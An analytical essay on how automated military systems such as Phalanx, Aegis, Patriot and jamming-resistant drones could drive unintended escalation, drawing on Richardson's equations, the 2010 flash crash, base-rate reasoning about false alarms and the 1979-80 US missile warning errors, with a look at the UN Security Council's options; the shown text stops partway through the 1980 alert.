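# AI at machine speed, unintended military escalation and the UN Security Council

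## Automated military systems, escalation and the Security Council in outline

Armed forces use automated systems to watch for attacks, pick out targets, shoot down missiles and steer drones. Many of these systems work at machine speed, which means they act and react faster than a person can understand what is happening and step in. If two rival states both rely on them, an incident could grow into a wider fight before anyone in authority had decided to start one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts how governments have paid growing attention to military AI at the United Nations since 2023, notably in the General Assembly and the Security Council.

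Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. A surveillance drone from one of them loses its radio link and follows its programmed course towards the other side's destroyer. After a week of missile alerts, the destroyer's crew has left the ship's close-range gun in automatic mode, so the gun shoots the drone down. An uncrewed boat shadowing the destroyer has standing permission to respond to gunfire, and it launches a small missile. The destroyer's defences stop the missile and fire on the boat. Half a minute has passed, and officers in the two headquarters have seen symbols disappear from a screen. Neither staff can yet tell its government who fired first or whether anyone meant to.

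The scene is invented, but some of its parts already exist. Ships have carried guns with an automatic mode for more than forty years, and drones that can keep operating without a communications link are common over Ukraine. On the public evidence, an armed boat with permission to fire by itself is still conjecture, and without the boat the exchange stops after one shot. Whether such an exchange could continue therefore depends a good deal on what each kind of system can do alone and how long its operators have to intervene.

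### Kinds of system, and the time their operators have

Ship defences are the oldest case. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that protects a ship at short range, since 1980. According to a US Navy fact file, the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then judge whether it has killed it, all without help. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, calls such guns a final line of protection when a threat is seconds from impact, and says they respond faster than humans can. But according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a sailor normally controls Phalanx directly and switches on the automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a person can track. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, adds that the Navy relied on the gun in the Red Sea against missiles from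 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen.

Ships have little time to respond to low-flying missiles, partly because the Earth's curvature hides the missiles until they are close. A radar 15 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in under a minute and a half. At three times that speed, it takes less than half a minute. Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, is designed to respond within that time. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file describes an automated chain from detection to kill, with a radar that can hold more than 100 tracks at once. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, explains that the crew sets the conditions under which the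 system may engage, and that the system's authority varies with the mode. USS Carney, an Aegis destroyer, engaged Houthi weapons 51 times on one deployment. Task & Purpose reported its captain's estimate that it took nine to 20 seconds to spot a missile, judge whether it was inbound and in range, and make sure that no sailor was out on deck.

The best-documented example on land is Patriot, a US missile defence system that nineteen countries operate. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, argues in *Patriot Wars* that the semi-automatic mode cannot cope with ballistic missiles because those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. Hawley thought the automatic mode was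 unsuitable from the start for use against aircraft, where the picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely.

All these defences respond only to things that come into view, which limits the harm they can cause by themselves. Commanders want them to do more. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) reports a speech by Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's missile defence command, who wants systems that identify a threat and choose the interceptor themselves. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. Gainey expects drone swarms large enough to overwhelm current defences.

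In Ukraine, jamming is driving the move towards autonomous drones. Both armies fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive craft that a pilot steers by live video, and both try to cut the other's radio links. The usual response is "last-mile targeting", which the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes. The pilot clicks on an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone then follows and strikes that object even if the link fails. One developer, who sells modules for this, told the newspaper that in preliminary results they had raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Trench Art dates large-scale use of the technique on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The drone guides itself only in the terminal phase, which Forces News puts at the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18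 seconds, and the pilot cannot call off the attack in that time if the link has failed.

People control the use of weapons more directly with larger uncrewed aircraft and ships, at least for now. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, which fly much of a mission by themselves while a human pilot flying with them oversees any use of weapons. Horowitz describes a possible second generation that a commander could authorise in advance to attack enemy bombers. At sea, Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with Magura boats, which distant operators steer by satellite link. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 calls for a new four-star command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and bring together the services' scattered drone efforts, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

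Decision-support systems filter data, propose targets or recommend actions, and people make the decisions. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, notes that US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reports that the campaign ran at a tempo that human-only targeting could not have sustained, and points to targeting errors during the strikes. The time limit on each decision comes from the number of proposals awaiting review, not from the speed of a missile. A staff that must clear 120 proposals an hour has 30 seconds for each, whatever the rules require. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes how this can lead to human approval in name only, once there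 are more targets than any operator can review.

Missile warning leaves more time and carries the highest stakes. Satellites such as those of the US Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of a rocket launch, computers estimate where the missile is going, and officers judge whether the alarm is real. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so everyone involved has only minutes to act. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Horowitz, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The Soviet Union moved partly away from human control with Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear attack. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) cites Perimeter as an example of autonomy based on a preset sequence of actions rather than AI.

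### Where a person still approves the shot

The "loop" in that phrase is the process from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An FPV drone that has lost its link does not meet this definition, even though its pilot can no longer control it, because the pilot selected the target.

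A person on the loop may not add much control. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. ARI argues that short decision windows and trust in the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and it wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. However, ARI would exempt time-critical defences, which are the systems that fire first in the strait.

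Some American specialists would drop the "loop" vocabulary. Deveraux argues that a person is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, and Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment. They have a good case when the question is who is responsible afterwards. But the last few seconds before a weapon fires matter more for escalation than they allow, because an officer who sets its limits hours earlier cannot know what the other side's machine will do.

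US policy does not require a human in the loop, although senior officials sometimes say that it does. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It also exempts systems that defend bases and ships from the extra review by senior officials that some other autonomous weapons must pass. Horowitz explains that existing checks on those systems are considered good enough. Those checks may be enough for reliability, but the exemption means that the weapons most likely to fire within seconds in an unplanned encounter do not get the extra review.

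Practice is more cautious than the rule. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes current American concepts in which AI may detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to engage. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. It found that both sides use automated tracking, navigation and terminal guidance, but operators still choose the targets. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.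 But one developer who works for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability to do this, and expected its use to spread within 18 months.

Sources disagree on whether fully autonomous weapons have been used in combat. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that around the middle of 2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any human involvement in the decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal, and Ukraine officially fields no such weapons. Creutz mentions the alleged use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against forces in Libya in 2020, and considers it unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have ever killed anyone on a battlefield. Blackburn (2026), in *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'*, wrote in August that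 there had been no confirmed use. But GIGA (2026), a German research institute, writes of autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and ARI says autonomy in lethal systems has existed for half a century.

Much of the contradiction comes from differing definitions. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore would count only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others think that selecting already includes identifying and that adding the word excludes too many weapons. A broad definition covers any weapon that can shoot without a trigger pull for each shot, so Phalanx has qualified since 1980. If the term covers only machines that seek out and kill people without a human choosing the target, the public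 record contains an unconfirmed claim from Ukraine and a few contested cases. The broad definition is more useful for studying unintended escalation, because shooting down an aircraft or sinking a ship can start a crisis whether or not the weapon was seeking out people.

No public evidence shows two rival armed systems facing each other today, both able to fire without human approval. Phalanx in automatic mode can fire at an anti-ship missile, but a person launched that missile, and it has no further choice to make about the conflict. Drones that chase other drones are a closer case. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's Shahed attack drones have begun to manoeuvre to avoid interceptors, and that software could react to this better than a pilot on a delayed video link. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister says that fully automated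 interceptors do not exist yet, but that some devices have part of the technology. Such a pursuit would be a true loop of action and reaction, with very short rounds, but it would end when the interceptor hit or missed, and neither machine could widen the war. Deveraux expects protective drone swarms to fight enemy drones in future. Cyber operations, in which AI agents have begun to take part, are harder to observe from outside.

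### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, or the crossing of a threshold that one side thinks important. It can be deliberate and can happen without automated systems. For example, a government that has fought only at sea might bomb its opponent's ports to force a settlement, intending the other side to see the bombing as escalation.

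Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Their commanders largely expected China to stay out, but China's leaders saw the advance as a threat to their own country and sent in an army.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody with authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, interference produced a false missile track at a Patriot unit, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order made them fire, and a missile hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley describes this as friendly fire, but it would have been accidental escalation if the aircraft had belonged to a neighbouring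 state outside the war and that state had hit back.

Automation makes inadvertent escalation harder to distinguish from accidental escalation. The destroyer's captain in the strait did not decide to shoot at that particular drone, but did choose the automatic mode. That choice is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving authority to use force in advance, in this case to a machine. If the gun fired at the sort of object the captain had set it to fire at, the escalation is inadvertent, because the captain intended the act in a general way but misjudged how the rival navy would take it. If the gun misidentified a civilian aircraft as a missile, the escalation is accidental, because nobody intended the act. Better testing can make accidental escalation less likely by reducing malfunctions, but it does nothing about a weapon that works as its owner wished and alarms the other side.

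Diplomats usually use the phrase "unintended escalation" for both. In June 2026, governments and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first UN-hosted discussion devoted to military AI. Many argued that military AI raises this risk by leaving less time for informed judgment and more room for errors and malfunctions, according to Klare. The United States did not attend. Some analysts go further and fear a "flash war", a rapid, unintended conflict driven by interacting automated systems, like a stock market flash crash.

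### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, so any nine members can force a discussion. Creutz observes that great powers lead the development of autonomous weapons. Several of these powers are permanent members and can therefore veto any resolution on such weapons. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent research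 organisation that follows the Council, finds that divisions, particularly among the permanent members, have limited agreement on formal texts about technology.

The Council's options range from informal meetings to binding decisions. The least formal is the Arria-formula meeting, which one or more members call and which has no official outcome. Members can also run an informal expert group at working level, which needs no formal decision. In formal meetings, such as the open debate of 24 November 2026, members speak on the record. Secretary-General António Guterres warned them at that debate that AI was driving greater autonomy across military functions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A presidential statement is a formal text that the Council adopts by consensus. It ranks below a resolution, but any of the fifteen members can block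 it, whereas a resolution can pass over the objections of several elected members. Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, but whether a resolution contains a binding decision or only a recommendation depends largely on its wording. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force only after a finding under Article 39 of the Charter, such as a threat to the peace.

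## How two automated systems can escalate against each other

Suppose both navies in the strait had armed systems, A and B, with permission to fire. A misclassifies the stray drone as an attack and shoots it down. B detects the gunfire, classifies it as a hostile act under its rules, and launches a missile. A's radar detects the missile, and this time A correctly classifies it as an attack. A destroys the missile and fires on B.

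The exchange can continue without any malfunction. Each system follows its owner's rules at every step, and each side's records would show a series of defensive acts. A may have been wrong about the drone, because of a false alarm or a badly written rule, but its response leads B to attack, so by the second round A has real evidence of an attack. No officer can see both sets of records, which together might make it possible to trace the fight back to a lost radio link.

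The loop breaks easily, however, because it continues only if B can detect what A does, B's rules count it as hostile, and B has the authority and weapons to reply. Even then, the exchange dies down if each reply is weaker than the act that provoked it.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the First World War, worked out when such a loop fades and when it grows. He had a much slower contest in mind, the arms race between two states, and described it with a pair of equations:

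dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one side's level of armament, y is the other's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term ky is the reaction to the rival, so the first side arms faster when the rival has more arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax is restraint, because arms take money and effort, and a large arsenal is harder to add to than a small one. The constant g is grievance, meaning any motive to arm that would remain if the rival had no weapons. The second equation has the same parts for the other side, with l for reaction, b for restraint and h for grievance.

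If the first side adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the second side builds until restraint balances its extra reaction, which happens once it has added l/b units. The first side then responds by adding k/a times that amount, so one trip around the loop turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. The race settles if ab is greater than kl, because each round of additions is smaller than the last, and runs away if kl is greater than ab, because each round is larger.

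Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which the first side settles:

x = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl)

If a, b, g and h all equal 1, each side settles at 2 units when k and l are 0.5, and at 10 units when they are 0.9. When k and l are 1.1, the formula gives −10, an impossible arsenal, and both sides arm without limit. The full solution of the equations leads to the same condition, because its larger growth rate, ½[−(a + b) + √((a − b)² + 4kl)], is negative when ab exceeds kl and positive when kl exceeds ab.

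The condition does not include grievance, so two bitterly hostile states can have a stable race, and two states with little against each other can have a runaway one. Speed alone also does not turn a fading exchange into a growing one. If all six constants double, everything happens twice as fast, but ab and kl both quadruple, so whichever was larger stays larger. Faster machines could still make an exchange grow indirectly, if some of the restraint used to come from officers who no longer have time to apply it.

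Richardson's equations leave out a great deal, including bankruptcy, treaties and changes of mind. He knew this, and called them a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think. That is a fair description of two machines following rules, though it is doubtful as an account of how governments set budgets.

### A worked example in rounds

Weapons respond in separate steps, so counting rounds is simpler than solving equations. In one round, system A acts, system B responds, and the response reaches A's sensors. The multiplier is the factor by which each round changes the intensity of the exchange, measured, for example, in shots fired. After n rounds, the intensity is the starting intensity times the multiplier to the power n. The number of rounds before people can act is the time they need divided by the time one round takes (the loop time).

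If the multiplier is 1.2, each loop takes 2 seconds, and officers need 60 seconds to understand the situation and intervene, then 30 rounds pass before they do. By then the escalation has grown by a factor of 1.2 to the power 30, or about 237. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Multiplier per round | Loop time | Full rounds in 60 seconds | Intensity when people step in |
|---|---|---|---|
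| 1.2 | 2 seconds | 30 | about 237 times the start |
| 1.1 | 2 seconds | 30 | about 17 times the start |
| 0.9 | 2 seconds | 30 | about 4% of the start |
| 1.2 | 10 seconds | 6 | about 3 times the start |
| 1.2 | 2 minutes | 0 | people arrive during the first round |

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. Lowering the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the final intensity by more than nine-tenths. Most of the growth comes late. At 1.2 a round, the intensity after 52 seconds is about 114 times the starting level, so officers who stepped in then would face less than half as much fire as they would at 60 seconds. An exchange that fades can still do damage. At 0.9 a round, the shots fired over the whole minute add up to nearly ten times those of the first round.

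### A $23 million book

Two booksellers set up a loop like this by accident in 2011. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts how a researcher in his Berkeley laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

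Each rule makes some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a margin. But 0.9983 times 1.270589 is about 1.268, so every daily round raised both prices by almost 27%. Assuming a starting price of $100, the price would take about 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks, to reach $23.7 million.

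The price peaked on 18 April. Somebody then noticed, and the next day profnath's copy cost $106.23. bordeebook's price soon followed, falling to $134.97. A slow loop is safer only if someone is watching it. Each loop here took a day, which gave people plenty of time to intervene, but neither seller was paying attention.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes an account of what happened next by the staffs of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

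*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies the feedback loop in that rule. Selling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose programs may buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first but also resold them to one another, which added to the volume. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

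By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none before reopening with an auction. Prices steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

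The stock market took longer to turn. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points, or about 5.5%, in the five minutes before 2:47. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Some individual shares fell much further, including one that had opened above $40 and traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled them.

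Authorities put the loss in the 2010 flash crash at $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Bloomberg's count, cited in ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), was $862 billion over 20 minutes. Most of the loss was temporary. The Dow was down 1.5% at 2 p.m. and closed down 3.2%.

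CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed that the fund's program was to blame, replying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On this evidence, the traders' programs did roughly the same thing on 6 May as on other days, but the sale was unusually large and there were too few buyers. This makes the case more like the exchange in the strait than it would be if the programs had malfunctioned.

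Deception also played a part. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, admitted using a program that afternoon to place huge sell orders and withdraw them before anyone could accept them. The orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the market before the program cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The CFTC found that they contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Someone who wanted two navies to fight could similarly try feeding false signals to their sensors.

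### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an article listed by CNAS (2018), Scharre contrasted battlefields with stock markets, where regulators have installed circuit breakers that take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly. Battlefields have no such safeguard, so a "flash war" could keep going. Scharre restated the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, saying that armed forces automate to react faster and that their rivals feel pressure to do the same even if they distrust the machines. Eventually the two sides' systems may interact too fast for people to control the escalation, and neither side can call a time-out.

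*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how an unintended war might start between two swarms of autonomous weapons operating close to each other in a severe crisis. A swarm that waits to be sure of an attack may not survive it, so its software has to evade or shoot back within a split second. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden movement by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could trigger that response. During the Cold War, missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to check again and catch false alarms. Fully autonomous swarms would leave no time for that check.

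Altmann and Sauer use the Amazon book and the flash crash as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen. They credit circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities with stopping the crash, but Schapiro testified that the Dow's fall of 9.16% from the previous close was too small to trigger the market-wide halt. It was the Chicago exchange's own five-second pause that helped, and it covered only one contract, the E-mini. The pause worked because every E-mini order passes through that exchange, which can hold up all the traders at once. An official advisory committee still thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Two rival navies have no shared exchange, so they would have to build any pause into their own systems or agree on one in advance.

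As Altmann and Sauer accept, the argument does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons, because an escalation loop needs two systems that can respond to each other.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Neither side can test its system against the other's real one, because both keep their systems secret. Altmann and Sauer say armed forces could not test or train for these interactions beforehand. ICRAC, a committee of arms-control specialists to which both belong, makes the same argument. Scharre agrees that good results in testing do not show how a system will interact with an enemy's.

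Under Richardson's condition, stability depends on kl and ab, but A's engineers know only k and a. The booksellers had the same problem, because the outcome depended on both pricing rules and neither seller had checked the other's. Profnath's rule looks harmless when tested alone, since it only ever undercuts a rival's price. Bordeebook's rule would also have been harmless against a seller who undercut by 25%, because 0.75 times 1.270589 is about 0.95 and the prices would have drifted down.

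Despite secrecy, armed forces can learn something about each other's systems by studying captured equipment and running exercises against mock opponents, and Scharre thinks a war like the one in Ukraine can provide good test data. But those data come from a war already under way. When the concern is a war nobody chose, the first encounter matters most, and it would probably come in peacetime between systems that had never exchanged fire. A software update could also make last month's test results obsolete. An armed force could still partly protect itself by keeping its own replies weak. If A never answers with more than half the force it receives, the exchange grows only if B more than doubles what it gets back. But an enemy who learns of this rule can exploit it.

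Civilian research on AI agents describes similar problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and includes destabilising dynamics among the factors behind them. Two navies that want to avoid war but end up shooting fall somewhere between miscoordination and conflict. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) warns of systemic risk as AI agents begin to trade with one another faster than people can directly oversee. Neither paper measures how real weapons would interact.

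Agents built on language models may be harder to describe with a fixed multiplier, since their replies can depend on context and wording. That could make them more restrained than a simple rule, or less predictable. A commander can tell a human officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the officer to work out what that means in a given situation. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way, though he thinks it might.

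### How far the market analogy holds

Runaway loops start unusually easily in markets. Sending an order costs almost nothing, and Schapiro described how the effects of an order in one stock can spread to other markets and trigger programs there within milliseconds. Armed forces, by contrast, have to move physical objects, and their supply of them is limited.

Scharre raises much of this objection himself. AI will do little to shorten the time that missiles and aircraft need to cover long distances, so people can still intervene. He estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, that a full missile exchange might last several hours, and that even a lightning ground invasion would take days.

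But flight time doesn't limit the pace of the exchange if B replies as soon as it detects a launch, because its own missile can leave while A's is still in the air. Even if a missile takes only 83 seconds to arrive, the two systems could go through about 40 rounds of launches before the first impact, at 2 seconds a round. Distance would delay the damage, but officers would still have to deal with the weapons already in flight.

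Ammunition sets a firmer limit. Suppose a ship carries 96 missiles, fires one in the first round, and increases its fire by a factor of 1.2 each round. It runs out in the 17th round, after 34 seconds. The 237-fold growth in the worked example could therefore never happen, but 96 missiles would still be more than enough to start a war in the strait.

The strongest reason to doubt that a flash war could spread is that military systems seem to have fewer automatic connections than financial markets. In the 2010 flash crash, arbitrage programs automatically linked futures to shares. No public evidence points to a similar link that would spread a naval skirmish to a land border a thousand kilometres away without orders from a headquarters. An exchange between machines would therefore probably stay local until people decided to widen it.

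In other ways the analogy understates the danger of war. Falling prices attract buyers, who help limit the fall, whereas damage to a fleet does not make its owner less inclined to shoot. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that same evening, but the sinking of a ship is irreversible. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above states can enforce common rules as regulators do in a market.

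The sceptics have some historical support. Scharre says there are no real examples of accidental wars, although there are many cases of miscalculation. The record comes almost entirely from periods when people made the decision at each step, so it is weak evidence about two automated systems. It does suggest that leaders can often stop after an incident if they have time. Scharre's more modest worry is that automated weapons could make stopping harder. During a crisis, they might shoot something down in an exchange lasting perhaps a minute. A public angry about the dead might then demand retaliation, and leaders might choose war in response.

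The physical objection is most convincing on land and in long-range air and missile campaigns, where movement takes hours or days. It also applies, though less strongly, to nuclear missiles. It is weaker for ships, aircraft and drone swarms at close quarters, which can exchange fire within seconds but soon run short of weapons or targets. Machines could plausibly fight a violent local incident in those conditions, but not a whole war.

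It is weakest in cyberspace and electronic warfare, where signals travel almost instantly and a reply uses little or no ammunition. Scharre expects that large-scale machine warfare on the physical battlefield is perhaps 30 or 40 years away, but thinks cyber attackers and defenders will have to hand control to machines much sooner. He notes that Russian cyberattacks have already taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

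## False alarms, and people with little time to question them

The exchange in the strait began when system A mistook a stray drone for an attack. Warning and identification systems make such mistakes partly because their engineers have few examples of real attacks. Nobody has a recording of a nuclear attack, or of the opening salvo between two modern navies. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe how an American satellite system coped with this by comparing the infrared glow of a suspected launch with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off a similar glow, so a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks them up.

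A system may also face conditions its designers did not plan for. Patriot was suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq in 2003 its crews faced very few missiles and many allied aircraft. Opponents also deliberately deceive sensors. American troops used inflatable tanks to mislead German forces in 1944, and militaries now use decoys and false radio signals to mislead radars. An opponent who learns which objects a system misclassifies can deploy more of them.

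### How often an alarm is right

Even a very accurate system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if the event it watches for is rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will give about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one. In symbols, the chance that an alarm is real is

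(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. This is the base-rate problem: the rarity of attacks outweighs the accuracy of the detector.

Two alarms can be much stronger evidence of an attack than one. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The first raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, and the second raises them to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. But this works only if the second system is independent, meaning that whatever fooled the first has no effect on it. If both systems draw on the same flawed data, the second will sound whenever the first does, whether or not there is an attack, so its alarm adds no evidence.

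Most real pairs of sensors probably lie between those extremes, and even a little shared error makes an alarm from both much less reliable. If the second system also gives a false alarm in one out of ten cases where the first does, an alarm from both is right only about 9% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| Two independent alarms | about 91% |
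| Two alarms, with one in ten of the first system's false alarms shared | about 9% |
| Two alarms from the same flawed data | about 1% |
| One alarm during a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

The last row shows why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. Officers are right to take it more seriously then, because an attack is more likely. But forces are moving and rivals are jamming and probing each other, so the false-alarm rate measured in quieter times may no longer apply.

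### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 times between January 1979 and June 1980 when US duty officers conferred about a possible threat to North America, or about once every four days. None was an attack. In 1979 and 1980 four alerts went to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference" of more senior officers. One was caused by a rocket body falling out of orbit, one by a Soviet training exercise that launched four missiles from submarines, and two originated inside the American computers.

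The first of these began shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A massive Soviet strike appeared on screens at the Pentagon's main and reserve command posts and at NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, disputes this, explaining that software simulating an attack had passed from a test into the live display and that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

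Officers had to work out within minutes whether the attack was real. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO says they needed less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

The second false warning started at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Less than two minutes after the first alarm, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's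 display also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

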